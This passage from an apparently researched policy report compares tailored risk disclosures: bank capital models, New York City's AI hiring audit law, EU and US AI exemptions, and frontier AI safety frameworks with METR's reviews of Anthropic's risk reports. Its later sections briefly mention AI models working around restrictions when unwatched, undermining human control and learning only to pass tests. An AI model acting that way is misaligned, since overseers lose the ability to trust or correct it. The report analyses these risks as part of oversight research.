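The German study found the worst mismatch between risk weights and losses under the same advanced approach. This is compatible with the other result because the German finding concerns the level of the figures, while the other concerns their order. If the companies that borrow from three banks default at rates of 1%, 2% and 4%, and the banks' models predict 0.5%, 1.2% and 2.5%, every prediction is much too low but the ranking is right. The standard approach would give all three banks the same weight, so it wouldn't rank them. In Germany, the models that determined capital were also somewhat better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default, even though their estimates were too low.

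So banks' internal models probably misled regulators by understating how much capital banks needed, but they may have ranked banks by risk at least as accurately as fixed weights would. The understatement is the bigger problem for a supervisor setting capital requirements, though an investor choosing between banks may still prefer the flawed estimates.

The evidence for this defence has limits. Bruno and colleagues mostly compare banks with each other, and those banks may differ in ways that affect both measures. Only about a fifth of their observations come from banks without internal models. Investors may also consider the published risk weights when they value shares, in which case share prices are not a fully independent check.

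Inspections by European supervisors also give mixed evidence on whether banks understated risk. Beyer and Kund count 267 inspections between 2014 and 2020 after which supervisors made a bank hold more capital until it fixed its model. The extra capital came to at least €10 billion, while the European Central Bank's fines over roughly the same period totalled €44.3 million. The most serious faults often concerned how banks handled their data, which looks at least as much like bad record-keeping as like deliberately understating risk. Beyer and Kund also cite 2026 research by Casellina and colleagues, which suggests that a sizeable share of models do not underestimate risk.

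Regulators have since tightened the limits on internal models, partly by setting a floor on the capital requirements the models can produce. Bruno and colleagues warn that this could make banks' figures easier to compare but less informative, particularly for corporate loans.

### Defaults leave a record

Researchers could catch these errors because the outcomes had been recorded. A lender notices when a borrower stops paying, and the German central bank recorded all banks' large loans in one register. Trading losses appear in a bank's accounts the same day. Supervisors still missed much of the problem, partly because they examined one model at a time and saw too few defaults for each to be sure it was wrong.

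Many harms from AI leave no such record. Birch's own files did not show which low-scored patients went into intensive care elsewhere, and when a hiring model wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant will usually never find out. If a deployer understated these harms, there might be no later count to check its figures against.

Reported rates of rare harms are hard to check even with perfect records. Beyer and Kund report that banks' models tend to be better calibrated for portfolios with more defaults, because there is more evidence to use in correcting them. Suppose a triage model causes one death per 10,000 patients, and a hospital with 5,000 patients a year reports half that rate. The chance of a year without a death would be about 61% at the true rate and 78% at the reported one, so a regulator could learn very little from one year without a death. Over ten years, the regulator would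 expect five deaths at the true rate and two or three at the reported one. That still might not be enough to distinguish the two rates, and the hospital would probably have replaced the model long before then.

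## What have deployers done with discretion under AI rules?

Some of the first AI laws let a deployer decide that it has nothing to report, whereas banks that understated their risk still had to report a number. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote, is the best-studied example. The city began to enforce it in July 2023, and researchers have since searched employers' websites for the reports it requires.

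### What employers must do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and the date it started using the tool. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them.

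The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use is a separate violation, so *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

An employer that publishes a bad result has still complied with this law. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the enforcing agency's answers to common questions, confirms that employers need not take any specific action on the results. Other laws against discrimination still apply, though, and a rejected applicant could use a bad result as evidence in a lawsuit.

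### One model, two sets of duties

The law covers a tool only if it produces a simplified output, such as a score or a ranking, that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" their own judgement. Under the city's 2023 rule, this means that the employer does one of three things:

- It relies on the output alone.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- It uses the output to overrule a conclusion that it reached in another way, such as a recruiter's opinion.

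Suppose two shops use the same model to score job applicants out of 100. Each shop also scores a phone interview and references, and offers a job to anyone whose weighted total is at least 60.

| | First shop | Second shop |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the model's score | 40% | 35% |
| Weight of the phone interview | 30% | 35% |
| Weight of the references | 30% | 30% |
| Total for an applicant who gets 20 from the model and 80 for each of the others | 56 | 59 |
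| Does the law cover the tool? | Yes | No |

Both shops reject this applicant, and both would have hired her if the model had given her 50. But only the first shop needs a bias audit, because the second gives the model's score the same weight as the interview. This resembles the railway that shortened its lease by a month to keep the debt off its balance sheet. The length of a lease is written in a contract, but the model's actual influence is harder to check, because a recruiter who has seen a low score may mark the interview down too, giving the model more influence than its official weight.

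Wright and colleagues point out that an applicant could be assessed by the same vendor's tool at two employers but be protected by an audit at only one. They recommend basing coverage on a tool's output, so that any system that scores or ranks applicants would be covered, however the employer says it uses the result.

### How an auditor computes an impact ratio

For each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates a selection rate, which is the share of the group's applicants who move forward. The main result is the impact ratio:

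impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

In the city's example, 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%) move forward, so the women's impact ratio is 0.98. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold.

The ratio is unreliable for small groups. In the same example, 7 of 17 Native American women move forward, which gives them a ratio of 0.79 compared with White men. If one more woman moved forward, the ratio would be 0.90.

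If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call this unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1, but if the employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 15 are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

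### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University's graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

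Of the 391 employers, 267 were advertising jobs in New York City, and 14 of these had published a report. It is tempting to conclude that the other 95% broke the law, but Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why a searcher might find nothing:

| What may explain the missing document | Would this be a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
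| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit legal risk | Yes, if it is using a covered tool |
| It sends the notice to applicants by email or post | No |
| It has put the document somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the rule requires a clear and conspicuous place for the results |

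A deployer that keeps an unfavourable audit private is clearly being evasive. One that decides its tool is not covered, or posts its report where it is hard to find on a website, may be evasive or may have made an honest mistake. Deployers can legally send notices by email, but that can't explain a missing audit report, because the report has to be online.

Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report is a breach or means that no report was due. The share of covered employers that published the required report could be anywhere from about 5%, if all 267 employers used covered tools, to 100%, if only the 14 that published one did. This range assumes that every employer with a report needed one, but one employer published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not apply to its tool.

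Of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, but the researchers could not verify this because they had no power to inspect the employers' hiring. One of the other three said that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that other employers had also given up the tools, even though the city had taken no enforcement action. So some reports are missing because employers changed how they hire. It is unclear whether applicants are better off, because the law does not require an audit of human recruiters.

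The pattern continued after the law's first few months. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. They cite an industry report that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applications. The gap between these figures may overstate noncompliance, because tracking software does not always score applicants and some of the companies may hire nobody in New York. They also found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have skipped the annual audit, stopped using the tool or posted the new report somewhere else.

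### Did employers withhold bad results?

The published figures look good, since only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the reports Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Several also had clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results.

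Employers have a reason not to publish low ratios, which could help a regulator or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may consider breaking the city's law less risky than publishing them. They know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, but the employer didn't answer their questions and may simply have stopped using the tool.

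Employers do publish some unflattering figures. Gerchick and colleagues examined a larger collection of 116 bias audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. In Wright and colleagues' sample, only 2.3% of ratios were that low, but much of the difference may come from counting audits instead of ratios. An audit like the city's example has 23 ratios. If each had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, and the chances were independent, 42% of audits would include at least one low ratio. Low ratios probably cluster in certain audits, which would reduce that percentage.

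Researchers could look for a sharp drop in the number of published ratios just below 0.8. If many were at 0.81 and hardly any at 0.79, the threshold would probably be influencing the results. Employers might have withheld bad audits, auditors might have chosen favourable data, or vendors might have adjusted their tools to treat groups more equally. Vendors' adjustments would be a real improvement for applicants, but researchers could not distinguish them from the other two causes using the published ratios alone.

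### What if the missing applicants were different?

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the city forbids auditors to guess. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants, and several lacked it for well over half. Auditors can leave these people out of the impact ratios but must report how many they left out.

To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all the missing applicants belonged to one group. If that group has *s* selected applicants out of *n*, and *x* applicants are missing, its true selection rate lies between

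s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit is the selection rate if the tool rejected all the missing applicants, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. Each limit was then divided by the highest selection rate in the audit, with the other groups' rates unchanged.

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and there are another 50 applicants of unknown sex:

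| Assumption about the 50 missing applicants | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|
| Leave them out, as the published audit does | 0.80 |
| All are women, and the tool rejected them | 0.53 |
| All are women, and the tool selected them | 1.20 |
| Half are women, and the tool rejected those women | 0.64 |

Across the published audits, the lower limit was below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios. This share fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others. Both figures measure how many ratios could be below 0.8 under each assumption, not how many tools discriminate. They are a good reason to distrust a comparison between one employer's ratio of 0.82 and another's of 0.88, but weak evidence that either employer's tool is biased.

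Auditors could narrow the range with little extra effort by reporting how many of the missing applicants the tool selected, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If the tool selected 22 of the 50 in this example, and the men's rate is still held at 50%, the women's ratio would be between about 0.63 and 1.02.

Auditors can also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids ratios based on very few people, but Wright and colleagues found that it removed 20% of the impact ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups. Applicants from the smallest groups may therefore be unable to learn from the audit how the tool treats people like them.

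### Choosing the data

Auditors should normally use records of real applicants. If there are too few for a "statistically significant" audit, they may use test data instead. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has not defined statistical significance, and it sets no requirements for test data in order "to allow for flexibility and development of best practices". The audit only has to include an explanation of where the data came from.

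Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of the reports used test data, and they could not identify the type of data in another 9%. One audit used a random number generator to score fake applicants. If such scores are unrelated to race or sex, every group will do about equally well in a large enough sample, whatever the real tool does. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. In these cases, discretion made the reports less suited to how the tools were used, because the results may have had no connection with real hiring.

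Employers may also pool their records with those of others that use the same tool. An employer can rely on an audit of the pooled records if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The employers can be hiring for different kinds of jobs.

Suppose a bank's tool selects 20 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women, so women are selected at 0.5 times the rate of men. The other employers in the pool select 2,500 of 5,000 men and 2,400 of 5,000 women. With the bank's records added, the ratio for the whole pool is 0.96, and the bank may publish that figure. If every employer in the pool publishes it, their reports will look consistent, but applicants to the bank won't be able to see that its own ratio is much worse.

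This may already be happening on a small scale. Gerchick and colleagues think reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably include results from the same analyses of HireVue's hiring tools. The rules allow employers to pool data, so duplicate results don't necessarily break them. Readers usually cannot tell how much of an employer's own data went into its audit.

Even the formula left room for interpretation. An impact ratio divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, so it should never exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could count as the highest. If one auditor leaves out a small group with a very high selection rate and another includes it, every other group's ratio will differ between the two audits, even with identical applicants. Gerchick and colleagues also could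 not find the date of first use, which the law requires, in 86% of the audits, or the type of job in 62%.

### State auditors found what the city had missed

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

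Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 issues concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. They work for a firm that carries out these audits, so they benefit if employers expect stricter enforcement, but their account matches DLA Piper's on the main findings. The 17 issues are possible breaches, and one company may account for several, so they do not show that more than half of the companies broke the law.

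The city had found all 32 companies in researchers' lists of published audits, so its review provided no information about employers that had published nothing. Null compliance does the most damage here because inspectors can at least read a flawed audit, but they may never notice an employer that publishes nothing.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find other breaches, but applicants can rarely know how much weight an employer gave a tool's score. Complaining was also difficult. According to DLA Piper, 75% of state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers are complying.

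The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread breaches. Timko and Schmidt report that it agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and another in part. But it declined to investigate why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding breaches without them. A random sample of employers with no published report would be more informative than complaints. Inspectors could ask each employer to demonstrate its hiring software and show how recruiters had used the scores in recent decisions. That would begin to distinguish employers that had no duty to report from those that had ignored or evaded it.

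Enforcement may now be getting stronger. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But the proposed rules it mentions concern hidden fees and AI chatbots, and the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* gives July 2023 as the effective date of the hiring rule. Better inspectors could catch more employers that misstate how they use a score, but they could do nothing about an employer that really does lower the score's weight from 40% to 35%.

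### Europe makes some exemptions visible

The EU AI Act lists uses that are normally high-risk, including hiring and the triage of emergency patients. Article 6(3) lets a provider, usually the company that developed the system, conclude that its system is an exception because it poses no significant risk of harm. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
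- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human review.
- It performs a preparatory task.

The exception does not cover systems that profile people. Profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's health or job performance. If Alder and Birch were in Europe, the triage model would almost certainly count as profiling, so its vendor could not avoid the high-risk category by pointing out that a nurse reviews every score. The vendor of a model that scores job applicants could not avoid it by citing the employer's official weighting either.

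A provider that uses the exception must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, stating which condition it relies on and briefly summarizing its grounds. In November 2025, the Commission proposed ending this registration requirement. The 2026 amendments appear to have kept it and postponed the high-risk rules for listed uses until December 2027.

When a provider registers an exception, regulators and competitors have a specific claim to challenge, which they lack when a report is missing in New York. But a provider that decides its system was never on the list has no exception to register. There will be little evidence about how providers use this discretion until the rules apply and entries accumulate. Even a large number of entries would not prove abuse, because many systems do perform minor tasks.

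### US agencies judge their own uses

American federal agencies similarly decide which of their own uses of AI are "high-impact" under OMB's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. A use is high-impact when the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them and provide human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive one of these safeguards in writing, for example if the safeguard would increase overall risk.

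The memorandum's test also depends on how much a decision relies on the AI's output. Suppose two agencies use the same model to flag benefit claims that may be fraudulent. One suspends payments on the basis of the flag and classifies the use as high-impact. The other has an official examine the whole file first and doesn't classify the use as high-impact. Both may be right, but if the second agency's officials approve nearly every flag after a glance, it should classify its use as high-impact too.

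Agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, so outsiders can see more than they can in New York. But the share of uses that an agency calls high-impact is a poor measure of its honesty, since an agency that runs hospitals should have a higher share than one that publishes economic statistics. The number of waivers is also ambiguous. An agency with none may apply every safeguard, or it may have classified its difficult cases as not high-impact. Comparing agencies that use the same product for the same task would rule out some legitimate reasons for classifying it differently. A researcher would still need records of how often officials rejected the system's advice to judge whether the remaining differences in classification were justified.

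## How comparable are the frameworks AI developers write for themselves?

New York employers and American agencies have to apply a definition that somebody else wrote, but until recently the companies that build the most capable AI systems had no such definition to follow. They chose which dangers to look for, devised the tests, set the thresholds and decided what to publish. Their reports therefore show how comparable reports are when the companies writing them have almost complete discretion.

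Deployers also depend on these reports. Suppose Alder, a hospital, is choosing between two developers' language models to summarise its patients' records. Its nurses can count the allergies each model leaves out. But the hospital can't easily test whether a model would work around a restriction when nobody was watching, or how well a developer protects its systems from thieves. For risks like these, it has to compare what the developers report.

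### What a framework contains

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for keeping severe risks from its most capable models at an acceptable level. METR, a nonprofit that tests such models, introduced the idea in 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025.

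Most of these frameworks are built from "if-then" promises. The company works out how a model could contribute to a disaster, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. It then describes a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that danger becomes serious, and tests whether its models reach it. If a model does, the company adds safeguards, such as filters on users' requests or tighter security for the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy the model). If the safeguards aren't ready, the company holds the model back.

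Some frameworks lack parts of this sequence. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting development in eight, and a stated intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing in only seven. The last omission could distort comparisons, because a model looks safer when testing doesn't draw out its full abilities.

The companies also chose different risks to cover. Meta's framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's adds harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Cohere's covers insecure code and illegal discrimination, which a hospital is more likely to encounter than biological weapons. If Meta and Cohere both reported following their frameworks, Alder would learn about two different sets of risks.

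### What two laws now require

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which also requires a framework.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the framework | The public, on the company's website | The EU AI Office |
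| What it must contain on thresholds | How the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk | Measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached |
| What the company decides | How many thresholds to have, where they lie and how to test for them | Where each tier lies, and whether to add other measures, such as estimates of risk |

Both laws narrow developers' choice of what to disclose, and the European law also limits the form a threshold can take. Neither requires companies to use the same threshold, so a developer could meet the Californian requirement by clearly describing a lenient threshold.

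SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) points out that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. The fine should make companies follow their frameworks, but it also gives them a reason to commit to less when they write them.

Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, alongside its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes criticism from Nathan Calvin, who called the new document weaker and objected that it had no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. Readers now have to check which of Anthropic's two frameworks contains a given promise, though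 this doesn't show that fear of fines weakened the new document.

### Twelve frameworks on one scale

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% on one it partly addresses, and 100% on one where its provisions are exemplary. Wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider".

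Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also took the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion and combined them, to see how well a company would do if it adopted every rival's best practice:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
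| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Companies could improve their governance a lot by copying each other, since banks and nuclear operators worked out long ago how to organise risk committees and audits. Copying would help much less with analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is tolerable and how to measure it, because there may be no good methods to copy yet. Readers need the analysis most when they compare two companies' risks.

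These scores measure written commitments, not whether companies follow through on them. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's properties and test results), although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. A company with careful practices but a short framework could score badly. Companies also earn points mostly for having a process, so a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model can score as well as a sensible one.

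Scoring also takes judgement. SaferAI put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The results differ partly because AI Lab Watch looks at more than frameworks. The SaferAI study is also inconsistent in its score for G42, an Emirati company, which gets 38% for governance in the results table and 42% in the discussion. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall. The gap between 34% and 8% probably reflects a real difference between the documents, but a gap of a few points means very little.

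### "May", "as appropriate" and "if deemed necessary"

Most frameworks let the company decide what to do in the situations where outsiders most want to know how it will act. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" qualifying major steps like pausing development. Executives usually have final authority. At OpenAI, leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks".

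Changing one verb in a framework can remove the only part an outsider could check. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed the company to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. By August the wording was "we may notify". A journalist who discovered that xAI had not reported such a case could show a breach of the first version but not of the second. New York's null compliance arises in a similar way, except that xAI wrote the exemption itself.

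Google DeepMind made similar changes in 2025. It had promised that its safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" through further testing. Now they "may be updated if deemed necessary". Its threshold for automated AI research had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. The new version refers only to "historical rates", so outsiders no longer have a specific figure to judge acceleration against.

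Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may simplify its public wording while improving its internal practices. Readers can't tell whether this has happened unless the company explains the change. When Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally from the third version of its policy in February 2026, it explained the decision at length, which let critics dispute it.

Companies also promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. They are more specific about protecting a model from theft than about preventing its misuse. A company that adopted every best practice would score 74% on protecting against theft and 40% on preventing misuse. Security teams can borrow established methods, much as federal agencies start from a common baseline.

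### Do the biological thresholds match?

Nearly all of the frameworks cover biological weapons in some form, so this should be one of the easier risks to compare. These are the first thresholds at three companies, as METR recorded them in December 2025:

| | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | Baseline in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "CBRN-3" | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Create or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and deploy it | None |
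| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, "uplift level 1" | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are fairly close. Both concern someone with some technical education but no expertise. Still, a model that helped a science graduate create a known biological threat, without helping to deploy it, could reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

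Google DeepMind's definition is harder to map onto either of the other two because it sorts people by resources instead of skill. A trained biologist with little money counts as a low-resourced actor but not as a novice. Conversely, a wealthy group with no expertise might fall outside Google DeepMind's definition but inside OpenAI's.

The baselines of OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ less than they seem to, since few people used generative AI in 2021. Microsoft's baseline creates a bigger problem because it rises whenever somebody releases a better free model. Its framework measures how much a model adds to currently available tools, including models that anyone can download. The same model could therefore be rated less risky than before without having changed.

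All of these definitions also depend on words such as "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe". Accountants from different countries disagreed about what "probable" meant, even though they had far more practice with that word than AI developers have with these.

Even a company's own evaluators may not know whether a model has reached the threshold for stricter safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied its stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model required them. A reader who saw only that Anthropic had applied them and a rival had not might conclude that Anthropic's model was more dangerous, even if Anthropic was just more cautious.

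The comparison also goes out of date quickly. The Anthropic threshold comes from a policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a further update to the company's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A buyer comparing a 2025 report with a 2026 one has to check whether the model, the threshold or both changed.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

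Some frameworks let a company lower its safeguards because of what a competitor does. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025 referred to competitors' models in this way, some more explicitly than others. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a model with a high-risk capability and no comparable safeguards, provided the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It promises to announce the change and to remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause, under which it would also press the US government to intervene.

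There is a reasonable argument for this. If an attacker can get the same help from an unprotected model, a filter on OpenAI's model inconveniences honest users and prevents few attacks. Safeguards also take time and money, so a company that keeps them may lose customers to rivals that don't.

However, the company first has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would do little harm. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably, because rivals keep some safeguards secret and companies struggle to measure even their own. Some harms also grow with the number of users. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice to one user in a million, a second chatbot with the same fault and 50 million users would harm about 50 more people, whatever the first one does. An attacker may also be able to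 combine two models with different strengths to do something neither makes possible alone.

Small concessions can accumulate too. If each company in turn accepts 5% more risk than its rival's last model posed, the risk is 63% higher after ten releases. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rivals would prevent this if every company made the same promise and judged its rivals correctly. A company that underestimated a rival's safeguards could still become less protective than that rival without knowing it.

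These clauses also make reports harder to interpret. Suppose ten criminals could each use either of two companies' models for a cyberattack. Withdrawing one model would prevent none of the attacks, because the criminals would switch to the other. Each company could therefore truthfully report that its model adds no risk beyond what its rival's model already poses, although withdrawing both would prevent all ten attacks.

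Specialists disagree about what the clauses allow. Stelling and colleagues read Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework as newly permitting comparisons with competitors. Williams and colleagues think the previous version introduced the idea and that the September update removed one of the relevant sentences. Williams and colleagues also find the EU Code ambiguous. It seems to let a company consider openly available models when deciding how well to secure its own model against theft, but it is less clear whether the company may do the same for safeguards against misuse.

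### Would early rules be the wrong rules?

Companies argue that nobody knows enough yet to fix the thresholds. Microsoft says its qualitative thresholds offer "important flexibility" while understanding of risk assessment is "nascent and evolving". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that static thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if others went ahead with weaker safeguards.

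A company that combined every developer's best practice in risk analysis would still score only 28%, so a regulator that made today's methods compulsory might lock in bad ones. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) also describes the science of losing control of AI as nascent. There are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a company's training may only teach its models to do well on the tests. A rule requiring a certain score could make that worse.

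But uncertainty about thresholds justifies only some of the discretion companies keep. They don't need better science to record who approved a release, publish their reasons for changing a framework, or write "will" when they are making a commitment. Cotra, who takes part in METR's investigations, thinks companies' claims are at present too imprecise for anyone to "verify" or "disprove", and wants them to publish much more of the underlying evidence. The companies' argument is therefore a fairly strong reason not to impose one biological threshold on all of them, but it only weakly supports withholding the evidence behind their own thresholds.

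### What an outside reviewer could confirm

In October 2026, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers read the internal version, which contained material Anthropic had withheld from the public. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept its conclusions.

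The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some of the withheld examples also suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

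Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal report and call their review "relatively lightweight". They could check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence in the report, but not whether Anthropic had left out anything important.

Reviews like this can still improve a report. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

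METR had much more information for its autumn study of the same subject. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that from August to October Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

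The public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Brinsa, Anthropic told the public "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but accepted that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but it made the answer look more certain than it was.

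METR could publish its main conclusions about the risk but not most of the reasons for them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, since rivals would read the report, but it leaves readers relying on METR's judgement where they previously had to rely on Anthropic's.

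The estimate METR made with more access was also imprecise. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. If evaluators with similar access to another developer estimated 2.5 times, readers could not confidently tell from the two figures which company was speeding up more.

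## Which limits keep tailored reports comparable?

METR's extra access to Anthropic told outsiders more about one company, but it did not put a second company's figures on the same scale. Six kinds of limit deal with comparison more directly. Each one leaves the deployer some of its choices:

| Limit | Choices it narrows | What the deployer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| A compulsory return, even from those with nothing to report | Scope and disclosure | Which systems to use |
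| A common figure beside the tailored one | Method and disclosure | What else to measure |
| A floor under the deployer's own estimate | Method | How to estimate, if the result stays above the floor |
| Shared test cases | Classification and method | How to rate its real cases |
| A template, recorded reasons and a public register | Disclosure | Which safeguards to use |
| An auditor whom the deployer neither chooses nor pays | Method, and anything else the auditor checks | Everything except who checks it |

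### A form from everyone

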